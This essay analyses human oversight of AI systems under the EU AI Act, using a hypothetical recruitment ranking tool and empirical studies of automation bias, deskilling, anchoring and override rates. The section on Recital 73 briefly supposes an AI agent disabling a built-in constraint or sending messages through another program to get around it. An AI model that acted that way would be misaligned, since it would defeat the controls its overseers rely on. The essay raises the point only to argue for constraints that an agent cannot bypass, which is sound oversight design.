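The best-known field study of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for detecting polyps. They compared only procedures done without the tool, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors in the study found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports these figures with a 95% confidence interval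 of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

The result matters for oversight because a doctor needs the same skill to catch a growth that the AI has missed. But the study has drawn serious objections. Once the tool was in place, the centres assigned procedures at random to be done with or without it, according to *Brainrot* (2026), but nothing randomised the comparison between before and after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further criticisms:

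- The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection.
- The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they look for growths.
- Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced lesions fell significantly.

Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that workload may explain the drop, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI tool was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors might find less without having lost any skill. The study is a reason to watch for deskilling, but it does not establish that AI caused the drop.

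Experiments on learning also raise the worry that some people will never acquire the skill. *Brainrot* describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with access to an AI assistant showed weaker conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, especially when they used the assistant passively. They also did not work significantly faster. Debugging is similar to oversight because both involve finding what is wrong with work that looks finished.

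*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles in three phases, with a simulated AI assistant that the researchers later took away. Participants asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. This may be because weaker solvers asked more, since participants chose whether to ask. In the researchers' statistical model, later skill was more closely tied to how much independent reasoning people kept up than to how often they asked for help.

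This suggests that an employer can limit the damage without giving up the system. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking led them to hand less of it over to an AI assistant. The paper also cites earlier work in which assistants that withheld answers prevented losses in later performance, but did not make people better than those who had never used AI. For the recruiter, the equivalent might be assessing a batch of applications each week with the ranking switched off. A junior recruiter who has only ever worked with the ranking would need this most. Article 26(2) also uses the present tense "have", so an employer cannot assume that checking competence once, in December 2027, is enough.

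### Does practice on known errors help?

Experiencing a system's mistakes is different from being told about them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, but were still at risk of following false advice. Sterz and colleagues recommend this kind of practice for overseers, but acknowledge that the benefits of training look inconsistent across studies.

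General AI literacy may not be enough to protect people from wrong AI advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave six diagnostic cases to 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received sound advice from a language model, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors given sound advice scored about 85%, and those given the flawed advice scored about 73%. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm from the errors, but it did not prevent it.

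The recruiter's course should mix correct rankings with the system's typical errors, such as a scrambled CV or a candidate marked down for a career gap. If every example were an error, the recruiter would learn only to distrust the system. The provider is best placed to supply these examples because it sees the system's errors across all its customers.

### When do explanations help?

Explanations seem to be the natural way to satisfy point (c). AESIA recommends explanations that move from the general to the particular and include counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have changed the result. For the ranking system, a counterfactual might be that the applicant would have scored 78 instead of 62 without the three-year gap.

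Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people did three tasks, including law school admission questions, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results. Adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

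In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but this mostly failed to alert the clinicians that the model was unreliable.

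*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies, with 731 participants, in which people solved mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. When checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to check it.

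If the screen shows that an applicant lost 16 points for an employment gap from 2021 to 2024, the recruiter can check the dates against the CV in a few seconds, whereas a label such as "low cultural fit" gives them nothing to verify. The recruiter still has to know that the gap may be parental leave and that penalising it may be unlawful.

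## Must the overseer see the facts of the case independently?

An explanation can describe the system accurately and still mislead the recruiter about the applicant. Suppose the applicant who lost 16 points for a gap from 2021 to 2024 spent those years on parental leave and kept a small firm's accounts two days a week. She mentions both in a paragraph at the end of her CV. The ranking system reads only the dated list of jobs, so it records three years without work.

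If the recruiter sees the score, the explanation and the extracted list of jobs, they can confirm that the list has a gap, that the gap lowered the score by 16 points, and that other applicants with similar gaps lost as much. But these checks only compare the system's result with its own record of the applicant. That record omits her bookkeeping, so the recruiter has to open the CV to find it. If the applicant had mentioned it only in a cover letter that the software never receives, the recruiter would need the letter, and if she had not mentioned it at all, they would have to ask her.

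A person who has only the system's information can at most correct its reasoning. In the hiring game of *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), the algorithm has information about an applicant's personality type but not the role, while the participant knows the role and learns about personality only through the recommendation. *The use of data from information systems in court proceedings* (2026) similarly holds that, in judicial review, a court should be able to assess whether the input data is complete, and an independent expert should be able to work back from the output to the input. The recruiter cannot judge completeness from the extracted list alone.

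Opening the CV could also prejudice the recruiter, because it may reveal a name or photograph that the system ignores. The software could hide those details and still show the full employment history.

### Does the Act require access to the case file?

As with the interview recordings, no provision expressly gives the recruiter a right to see the CV. Article 14(4) refers only to outputs, and the employer's duty on input data in Article 26(4) concerns the quality of the data, not who may see it. An employer could comply with that duty by feeding the system suitable CVs, even if the software then dropped a paragraph from one of them.

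There is still a good argument that Article 14 requires access in a case like this. Oversight must be effective and aim to reduce risks to fundamental rights. If the risk comes from facts the system leaves out, an overseer who cannot see those facts cannot reduce it. Point (d) also lets the recruiter decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and they would then need another basis for their decision about the candidate.

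The provider could reply that Article 14(4) requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". But recruitment software could easily link each score to the original application, so leaving the link out would be hard to justify on that ground. The argument supports requiring that the overseer be able to open any file, but not that they read every one. Data protection guidance goes further and says a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, but that guidance is about a different law.

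### What does "separately" mean in Article 14(5)?

The strictest rule on checking requires two people to separately verify a match made by a remote biometric identification system. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page describes these systems as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The Commission's *Biometrics* page gives the example of stadium cameras whose footage the operator compares with a database after an incident to identify offenders. A camera that checks visitors against a blacklist at the entrance is outside the category because visitors actively step in front of it. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner is also outside the category.

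According to *Recital 73*, the two-person rule exists because a wrong match has significant consequences, but it should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. The two people may belong to the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. Article 12(3), reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, requires the system to be able to log the input data that led to the match and the identity of the people who verified it.

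The law can waive this rule in areas such as policing and border control, where a wrong match can do great harm. Even then, under Article 26(10), police who identify someone from recorded footage may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of the system.

"Separately" most naturally means that the two people check separately from each other. Paragraph 5 does not prevent both from seeing the system's confidence in the match before they compare the faces. Suppose each person accepts a wrong match one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept it one time in 100. If a high confidence figure leads them to make the same mistakes, both will accept it one time in ten, the same rate as one person checking alone.

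Article 14 has no equivalent of paragraph 5 for hiring, so it does not oblige an employer to appoint a second recruiter. A provider of recruitment software might argue that the omission also means the recruiter does not need independent access to the facts, but that is much less convincing. Paragraph 5 applies "in addition" to the ordinary oversight measures, and it does not mention access either, perhaps because nobody can verify a face match without looking at the images. Recruitment software, however, can easily let a recruiter approve a recommendation without seeing the CV.

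The draft European standard on human oversight may reinforce the difference between remote biometric identification and other high-risk systems. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, has a heading for "manual reviewer independence mechanisms" only in its part on remote biometric identification. Its headings for all high-risk systems include automation bias and the interpretation of outputs, but not access to the case file.

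### Does it matter what the overseer sees first?

Access to the CV may help less if the recruiter has already seen the score, because of anchoring, the tendency to start from an initial figure and adjust too little from it. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) gives the usual explanation that adjusting takes effort and people tend to stop once they reach a plausible answer.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an anchor either before or after the relevant information, then made an estimate. On average, estimates moved 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came last. If the same figures held for a recruiter judging an applicant who scored 40 but deserved 80, the recruiter would settle on about 60 after seeing the score first and about 67 after seeing it last.

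One remedy is to have the recruiter judge the application before the score appears. Existing software may show its output first. On the platform studied in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters first see a list of recommended candidates, and can then ignore it and run their own searches.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the remedy of having people judge a case before they see the AI's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI system was right about two defendants and wrong about the third. In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing its assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2% gave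 the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group at the same step. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, people again judged more accurately if they had not yet seen the wrong assessment.

A recruiter's first judgment may be lost if the software simply asks for it again after showing the AI's score. An employer could keep both answers and send cases with large disagreements to a colleague.

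*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) found that people gave better final answers in cases with misleading AI advice if they had made their own judgment before seeing it. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, six of which came with misleading AI advice. With misleading advice, those who judged first got 53.5% of their final answers right, against 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. With good advice, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, not a significant difference.

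How much judging first helps depends on how often the system is wrong. In Yan's experiment, half the advice was misleading, which is more than most employers would tolerate. Taken at face value, a gain of 16.2 points on misleading advice outweighs a loss of 1 point on good advice only when more than about 6% of the advice is misleading. The 1-point loss may be due to chance, so the true threshold could be lower or higher, or there may be no threshold.

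Experts who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer are also less likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who first made a provisional diagnosis. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 91% and 90% respectively, and the AI alone reached 94%. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, so some of their independence may have reflected reluctance to reconsider. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, so an employer who wants a second look at disagreements should probably make it automatic.

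### Time, acceptance and independence in both directions

Judging a case before seeing the AI's output need not take much longer. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image on average in either order. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 US doctors used a customised version of GPT-4 on diagnostic cases. Doctors took 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 seconds when they went first, which was not a statistically significant difference. The difference rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. Accuracy was 85% with the AI first and 82% with the doctor first, also not a significant difference, and both were higher than the 75% that doctors scored without AI.

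The trial also showed the AI anchoring on the doctor's answers. When the doctor went first, the AI received the case, the doctor's answers and an instruction to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. If a recruiter's rating is meant to serve as a check on a language model's ranking, the software should withhold the rating from the model until the model has produced its ranking.

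People differ in whether they like judging a case before seeing the AI's output. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists found the AI less useful when they had to judge first. In a simulated hiring task, by contrast, Langer, König and Busch (2020) found that people who saw a ranking after forming their own view were more satisfied with their decisions and gained more confidence in their ability. The order had no significant effect on time or performance. The experiment could not show whether judging first helps people catch errors, because the ranking was always reliable and the task was easy. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a few very experienced clinicians described already choosing to work this way, consulting AI about a possible melanoma only if they were still unsure after their own assessment.

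The same routine may not keep the recruiter's skills from fading. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of 552 adults who practised checking health claims. About a week later, those who had seen the evidence before the AI's answer during practice did no better on new claims than those who had seen the answer first.

### Judging alongside the system or through it

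Hiding the score for a few minutes does not undo what a recruiter has absorbed from months of using the ranking. Baum and Laux distinguish between complementary intelligence, where a person and a system each form their own judgment, and hybrid intelligence, where the person's judgment depends on how the system represents the case. Their test is whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgment independently. A radiologist who reads a mammogram and also considers the AI's marks passes this test, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display fails it.

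The distinction is one of degree, and a person can move from one side towards the other. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and gradually learns to see danger as the system does, so their judgment remains hybrid even when they override an alert. Similarly, a recruiter who has seen software lower scores for thousands of career gaps may come to look for gaps first, and may mark the returning mother down before the software shows them anything. Baum and Laux argue that this shift erodes the partly independent assessment that effective oversight relies on.

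A recruiter in that position needs a comparison independent of the ranking. Baum and Laux suggest showing people where their judgment differs from independent benchmarks, and having someone outside the daily work review the system's overall behaviour. For example, a colleague who has never used the ranking could assess some of the same applications.

### Every case or a sample?

The main objection to independent review is that it removes the reason for using AI. If reading an application properly takes five minutes, 400 applications take more than 33 hours, or just over four working days for one person. An employer with enough recruiters to do that every day could fill its shortlists without the AI ranking. The objection is weaker when the AI is meant to improve decisions rather than speed them up. In Everett and colleagues' trial, for example, doctors who first did all the work themselves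 still improved with the AI's help.

Sampling is a compromise. Suppose the recruiter spends three hours and 20 minutes a day reading 40 randomly chosen applications with the scores hidden. If the ranking wrongly keeps 20 suitable applicants a day off the shortlist, the sample will include two of them on average. After a week the recruiter will have seen about ten, which may be enough to notice that several had taken parental leave. The software firm can then correct the penalty for everyone. But each day about 18 of the 20 will still be missing from the shortlist, so sampling is better at finding faults in the system than at protecting each applicant.

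*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) proposes a way to use the experts' time more carefully. An organisation gives some tasks to a human alone and some to the AI alone, and compares both with the usual combination of the two. It takes more measurements for whichever comparison needs more evidence, allowing for the cost of each measurement. An employer could use this method to find out whether the recruiter and the ranking together do better than either alone.

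The recruiter can also focus on applications that the system is likely to get wrong. In the mathematical model of *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), results are better when people work independently only on flagged cases than when they do so on every case. The model assumes that flagging uses no resources and happens before the person starts. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) tested a related design in which clinicians did not see the AI's unreliable predictions and judged those cases themselves. This reduced the overall harm from wrong advice, but the clinicians missed more conditions that were present.

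Flags have the same weakness as the score if they rely on the same data. The software can flag a three-year gap, but it can't flag a paragraph it never processed. The recruiter therefore still has to read a random sample of the original applications in addition to the flagged cases.

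## What power must the overseer have?

A recruiter who reads the whole CV may conclude that the returning mother belongs on the shortlist, but the mother stays near the bottom of the ranking until somebody moves her. Points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4) cover the power to do that. Point (d) concerns what the recruiter does with the system and its output in a particular situation, and point (e) concerns the running of the system itself. AESIA regards these two points as determining how much human oversight there is.

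### Setting aside an output and stopping the system

The Act does not define the verbs in the two points, but their ordinary meanings fit different moments in the recruiter's day:

- Not using the system: the recruiter knows that the software scrambles two-column CVs, so they assess one of them by hand and never put it through the ranking.
- Disregarding an output: the recruiter sees a score of 41, gives it no weight and decides from the CV alone. The decision may still agree with the score.
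- Overriding an output: the recruiter moves an applicant from 310th place to 12th, and the shortlist changes accordingly.
- Reversing an output: the software has already sent an applicant a rejection, and the recruiter withdraws it and puts them back in the running.
- Intervening in the operation: the recruiter turns off automatic rejection letters while the ranking keeps running.
- Interrupting the system: the recruiter stops the ranking for all 400 applications.

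Outside the text of Article 14, "override" often has a wider meaning. The European Commission's short summary of the article uses it for all of these powers.

A provider might read the "or" in point (d) as a choice and offer only the simplest option, letting the recruiter disregard the score. That would be enough if nothing happens until the recruiter decides. But if the software sends the top ten applicants to the hiring manager at midnight, disregarding a score doesn't change the list, and the recruiter could hardly oversee the system "effectively" without a way to replace its output. Reversal is harder to provide because it works only while someone can still undo the effects, and restoring an applicant's rank does not help her once the hiring manager has filled the job.

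The words "in any particular situation" let the recruiter decide case by case whether to follow the ranking. Software that allows changes only among the top 50 candidates, or only on the day the ranking appears, does not cover every situation, and its provider would have to justify the restriction as "appropriate and proportionate". The employer can still require a job-related reason for departing from the ranking, and equality law applies to the recruiter's choices as much as to the ranking itself.

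Under point (e), the system must come to a halt "in a safe state", another term the Act leaves undefined. Cutting the power to an insulin pump in the middle of a dose could be more dangerous than letting it run, so a safe stop might mean switching to a fixed dose set by a doctor and sounding an alarm. If recruitment software halts after 250 of 400 applications, the other 150 applicants may be missing from the hiring manager's list. A safe stop there would hold back the shortlist and any rejection letters, and leave every application open for someone to read.

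*Recital 73* adds that, where appropriate, the provider's measures should guarantee that the system is subject to "in-built operational constraints that cannot ..." and responds to its human operator. This adds little for a system that only ranks candidates, but it matters more for an agent that searches for candidates and writes to them. If the provider has built in a rule that no rejection goes out until the recruiter releases it, the agent must not be able to switch the rule off or get around it by sending the message through another program. Unlike a stop button, such a constraint works even when the recruiter isn't watching. A court could use the recital to interpret point (e).

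### Power on paper and in practice

Software with every control that Article 14 calls for gives an overseer only the technical power to intervene. They also need formal authority, meaning that their employer allows them to use the controls, and practical freedom, meaning that they will not suffer undue consequences for doing so.

Anyone can check technical power by overriding the system's output and following what happens. Suppose the recruiter moves the applicant to 12th place, but a nightly update puts her back in 310th. Or suppose the software requires the recruiter to choose a reason from a menu before saving a change, and the menu has no entry for a CV that the system misread. Both are what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options.

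People appointed to scrutinise a system can still lack formal authority over it. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Article 26(2) of the AI Act makes the employer responsible for ensuring that the overseer has formal authority. The recital describes this as authority "to carry out that role", so the recruiter needs only enough authority for an intervention to take effect, not general seniority. If the recruiter needs the head of recruitment to approve every override, the recruiter can only make proposals. The employer could instead name the head of recruitment as the overseer, but that person would then also need the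 competence and training that Article 26(2) requires, and would have to look at the cases.

Article 26(3), in the European Commission's edition, preserves an employer's freedom to organise its own staff and resources for carrying out the provider's oversight measures. That freedom is therefore a weak basis for an approval rule that stops those measures from working.

The phrase "necessary support" in Article 26(2) is the closest the Act comes to requiring practical freedom. On a narrow reading, support means a manual and a technician to call. A wider reading would include a manager who accepts a late shortlist when the recruiter stops the ranking, and who does not penalise the recruiter for a reasonable override that turns out badly. The wider reading fits better with the aim of effective oversight, because otherwise an employer could grant authority and then punish anyone who used it.

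The EDPS treats stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours as the basis of meaningful oversight. Article 26 mentions none of these, though a temporary recruiter who hopes for a renewal has more to lose by stopping the ranking than a permanent one. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one, so their definition would treat the recruiter's problem as one of intentions, not causal power. The classification makes little difference for the employer, because the employer created the problem and can remove it.

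### When must the employer suspend the system?

The recruiter may stop the ranking for an afternoon on their own judgment. Article 26(5) requires the employer to suspend the system as soon as the employer has "reason to consider" that it may pose a risk, which is a lower threshold than proof. If applicants returning from parental leave disappear from the top 50 for several weeks, that might well be enough to trigger this duty.

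This duty matters because overrides can hide a fault. A recruiter who puts 12 unfairly ranked applicants back on the shortlist every day helps those applicants, but the system's penalty for career gaps still harms the people the recruiter misses. The EDPS warns against treating human oversight as a safety net that justifies using a defective algorithm.

Article 26(5) does not specify who in the organisation must decide on suspension, so the recruiter needs a way to reach someone who can make that decision. That person needs to see the overrides together, because 60 corrections for career gaps in a week are evidence about the system, even if each one looks like an unusual case on its own.

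### How disagreement becomes costly

An employer can discourage overrides without forbidding them. In Poland's employment services, advisers had to justify a classification only if it differed from the algorithm's. Suppose the recruiter can accept a rank with one click but needs three minutes to explain a change. Twenty overrides would then take an hour, and the recruiter is already short of time.

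Written reasons are still useful. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examines decisions made in 2022 at the Swedish Public Employment Service, where an algorithm recommended whether unemployed people should look for work independently, get job-search assistance such as coaching from a private company, or receive more intensive support. Caseworkers who departed from a recommendation of job-search assistance had to record why. They did so 3,161 times, in 86% of cases in their own words, and Rambjer used the records to identify people who were left to search alone because their caseworkers expected them to find a job. An employer could keep such records but discourage recruiters less from disagreeing with the ranking by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where they agreed with it.

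Having to get approval is a bigger obstacle than having to explain. A Swedish caseworker who wanted to give someone job-search assistance against the algorithm's recommendation needed a committee's consent. The agency also strongly advised caseworkers against withholding this assistance when the algorithm recommended it. They had more freedom to choose between independent search and intensive support, so their discretion depended on which change they wanted to make. In Poland, the local managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides did so because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, according to the EDPS, and advisers had no clear guidelines on when to depart from the algorithm.

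Productivity targets can have the same effect without any rule about overrides, as Robodebt's volume targets did. If the employer rates recruiters by how quickly they fill jobs, a correct override that delays a shortlist by a day still counts against the recruiter.

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that earlier research explained overreliance mainly by people's cognitive limitations and neglected the circumstances in which they work. The article groups the influences on Polish advisers into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. An employer has to know which of these is causing overreliance before it can choose a remedy. For example, training against automation bias will do little for an adviser whose manager has banned overrides.

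### What can an override rate show?

Polish advisers changed fewer than 4% of the algorithm's classifications. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers in Spain followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Such figures are equally consistent with a good system that seldom needs correcting and with an overseer who has no power to correct it.

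Take two employers whose recruiters each override 16 of 400 rankings a day, or 4%. One employer's system gets 20 rankings wrong, and its recruiter corrects 15 of them and spoils one that was right, which leaves six errors. The other's system gets 100 wrong, and its recruiter corrects 16, which leaves 84. In general:

override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, h is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and f is the share of correct outputs that they override. The override rate alone is not enough to calculate all three.

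Advisers in the Polish system left more than 96% of its classifications of unemployed people unchanged, probably without confirming that each one was right. The law required help to suit each person's needs, but the ministry did no statistical analysis of those needs. It tuned the formula to put 20% of unemployed people in the first category, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, and later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. The actual shares were 2%, 65% and 33%, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG, and people in the third category had hardly any access to employment programmes.

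The rate also missed some of the advisers' influence. Some entered answers in the profiling questionnaire to get the category they wanted, so they had no need to override the algorithm. Swedish caseworkers could update a jobseeker's details and run the algorithm again, which may have been a proper correction. A log that counts only formal departures from the final recommendation would miss both practices.

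A high rate of disagreement is no easier to interpret. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers discussing families for whom they had a risk score. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they were unlikely to change their decision to match it, and said that it lacked context and gave too much weight to past data and certain risk factors. This could be sound judgment, or a habit of finding reasons to dismiss a useful warning. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people in badly designed jobs may also override outputs just to feel needed.

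An employer can learn more from how the override rate changes over time and differs between offices than from its level. If overrides halve in the month after the employer introduces a justification form, while the system and the mix of applicants stay the same, the form is probably the cause. If one office never overrides the ranking and another with similar applicants does so every day, the employer has reason to ask what the managers in each office have told their staff.

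### Does discretion bring back human bias?

An employer may have bought the ranking because its recruiters favoured graduates of their own universities. If the recruiters could override it freely, they could favour those graduates again.

Rambjer's results give this objection some support. The Swedish agency assigned jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random, so Rambjer could compare the choices of 892 caseworkers with an estimate of what would have happened if they had always followed the algorithm. One measure was the share of people left to search alone who found work, which should be higher if a caseworker is good at picking out those who need no help. The caseworkers' figure was 1.3 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm.

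The caseworkers also changed which groups got help. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects warranted, and caseworkers reduced this bias by assigning more natives to the programmes. But their departures from the algorithm lowered employment among natives, the group they had favoured, and left employment among immigrants unchanged.

This does not show that Sweden should have abolished discretion. By the agency's figures, the algorithm classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification, and the agency updated it in April 2023 because it performed poorly. Most caseworkers did worse than the algorithm, which counts against them, but they had some ability to predict outcomes. When they recorded that they were leaving someone to search alone because the person had good prospects, their choices were better than random.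 Rambjer concludes that other aims probably explain many of the departures.

Evidence from an American child welfare service is more favourable to discretion. Staff deciding which reports to investigate overrode the tool appropriately in most cases where its score was wrong, especially when it underestimated the risk. Disparities between groups were smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced, though not significantly different from those before the service introduced the tool. Discretion can therefore make decisions fairer or less fair, and an employer can only tell which by comparing the results.

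Point (d) does not allow the employer to remove the override altogether, but the employer can still review how recruiters use it. In hiring, the review could depend on how an override affects the applicant. Recruiters could freely add someone to the shortlist, because this leads to little more than an extra interview. Removing a highly ranked applicant may deprive that person of a job, so a colleague could check removals before any rejection goes out. The employer should also review a sample of the cases in which the recruiter agreed with the ranking, so that recruiters don't agree just to avoid review.

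Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. Green would therefore require a public agency to show that its proposed form of oversight works, and to obtain democratic approval, before it adopts an algorithm. Article 26 does not require employers to do either. An employer could still run the ranking alongside its existing process for a few weeks, with recruiters free to override it, and compare the shortlists before the ranking affects any applicant's chances.

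## When must the overseer be able to step in?

Putting the returning mother back on the shortlist helps her only if the recruiter does it before the hiring manager fills the job. Oversight can happen before a system runs, while it runs, or after it produces results. Before the ranking goes live, the recruiter could set a rule that the software may not reject anyone for a career gap alone. While it is running, they could hold back a suspicious shortlist. At the end of the week, they could review the decisions, reverse those they still can, and report the cause to the software firm. Article 14 does not specify which of these an employer needs. That depends largely on how soon a wrong output does harm and whether anyone can undo it.

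### Approving outputs and correcting them

Baum and Laux distinguish gates from switches by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. The shortlist would still go out if the recruiter were a switch, but not if the recruiter were a gate. Baum and Laux use "human in the loop" only for the gate and call the switch a "human on the loop".

In a scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and a computer at level 6 gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting on it. The two arrangements can look almost the same on the screen, but Baum and Laux argue that moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the kind of role the person has. For example, if a recruiter who checks the computer's shortlists is off sick, a shortlist waits for approval at level 5 but goes out unchecked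 at level 6.

A person whose click is required counts as a gate even if they never read what they approve.
A gate therefore ensures that the person has a chance to step in, but they may never use it.

People in a corrective role can act at different times. Baum and Laux distinguish three modes:

- Synchronous: the recruiter monitors the ranking and can intervene before a shortlist or rejection takes effect.
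- Asynchronous: the recruiter reviews logs every day or week, and any correction changes how the system treats later applicants.
- Anticipatory: the recruiter sets limits before the system runs, and revises them after seeing how it behaved.

Oversight is synchronous when the person can intervene before the particular output takes effect, however much time has passed. Suppose the software finishes a shortlist on Monday and holds it until Thursday. A recruiter who corrects it on Wednesday is overseeing it synchronously, though with a delay. If the software emails rejections within seconds, a recruiter who checks them a minute later is overseeing it asynchronously.

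One person can have several of these roles in the same system. In Baum and Laux's example of an autonomous car, the driver must confirm each lane change and can override the car's choice of route. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct, but the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity in advance.

Companies that use terms like "human on the loop" in their documents should define them, because regulators and researchers use them differently. In AESIA's 2025 guideline, a human on the loop corrects actions after they happen. Baum and Laux also apply the term to someone who is watching and can stop an output in time.

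### What does "in use" cover?

Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". The word "period" suggests the whole time from a system's first use until the employer retires it. A narrower reading would cover only the times when the ranking is processing applications, which would exclude a Friday review of the week's decisions. But the employer is still using the ranking when the recruiter does that review, and the recruiter's findings can change next week's results.

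Baum and Laux's account fits the broader reading. They distinguish the deployer's runtime, when the system is turning inputs into outputs, from the provider's runtime, which lasts from first deployment to decommissioning. A recruiter who reviews logs or adjusts limits is working outside the deployer's runtime but within the provider's.

Baum and Laux count limits set in advance as oversight only if someone can revisit them. They treat a choice that nobody can revise during the system's life as ordinary design. A cap that the software firm fixed before the sale may be a useful built-in measure, but it does not enable the recruiter to oversee anything. If the recruiter can see what the cap did and change it, the cap becomes part of the recruiter's oversight.

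The Act is less clear about when the employer must have somebody on duty. The Polish lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło observes in *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, that Article 26(2), read literally, specifies who should oversee a system but not whether or when anyone must. He rejects the conclusion that an employer may leave the system unsupervised. Article 26(1) requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. If the software firm's instructions require a check before each shortlist goes out, the employer needs a recruiter available then.

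### Can review after the decision be enough?

Reviewing decisions afterwards may be ineffective, even if the review takes place while the system is in use. The aim of oversight under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks, and a review cannot prevent harm that has already happened.

Wojdyło distinguishes between the two powers in Article 14(4) when considering how early the overseer must be able to step in. Point (e), on intervening in the system or stopping it, may only require that someone can correct faulty operation for the future, which later review could satisfy. Point (d) concerns the output in a "particular situation". If nobody can disregard, override or reverse an output, the overseer can only decide beforehand not to use the system in that case, which requires looking at every case before the output takes effect.

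Wojdyło gives the example of a system that monitors several thousand students during an exam and can remove anyone it flags for suspected cheating. A removed student loses the chance to take the exam, so the overseer has to see each proposed removal before it happens and have enough time to examine it.

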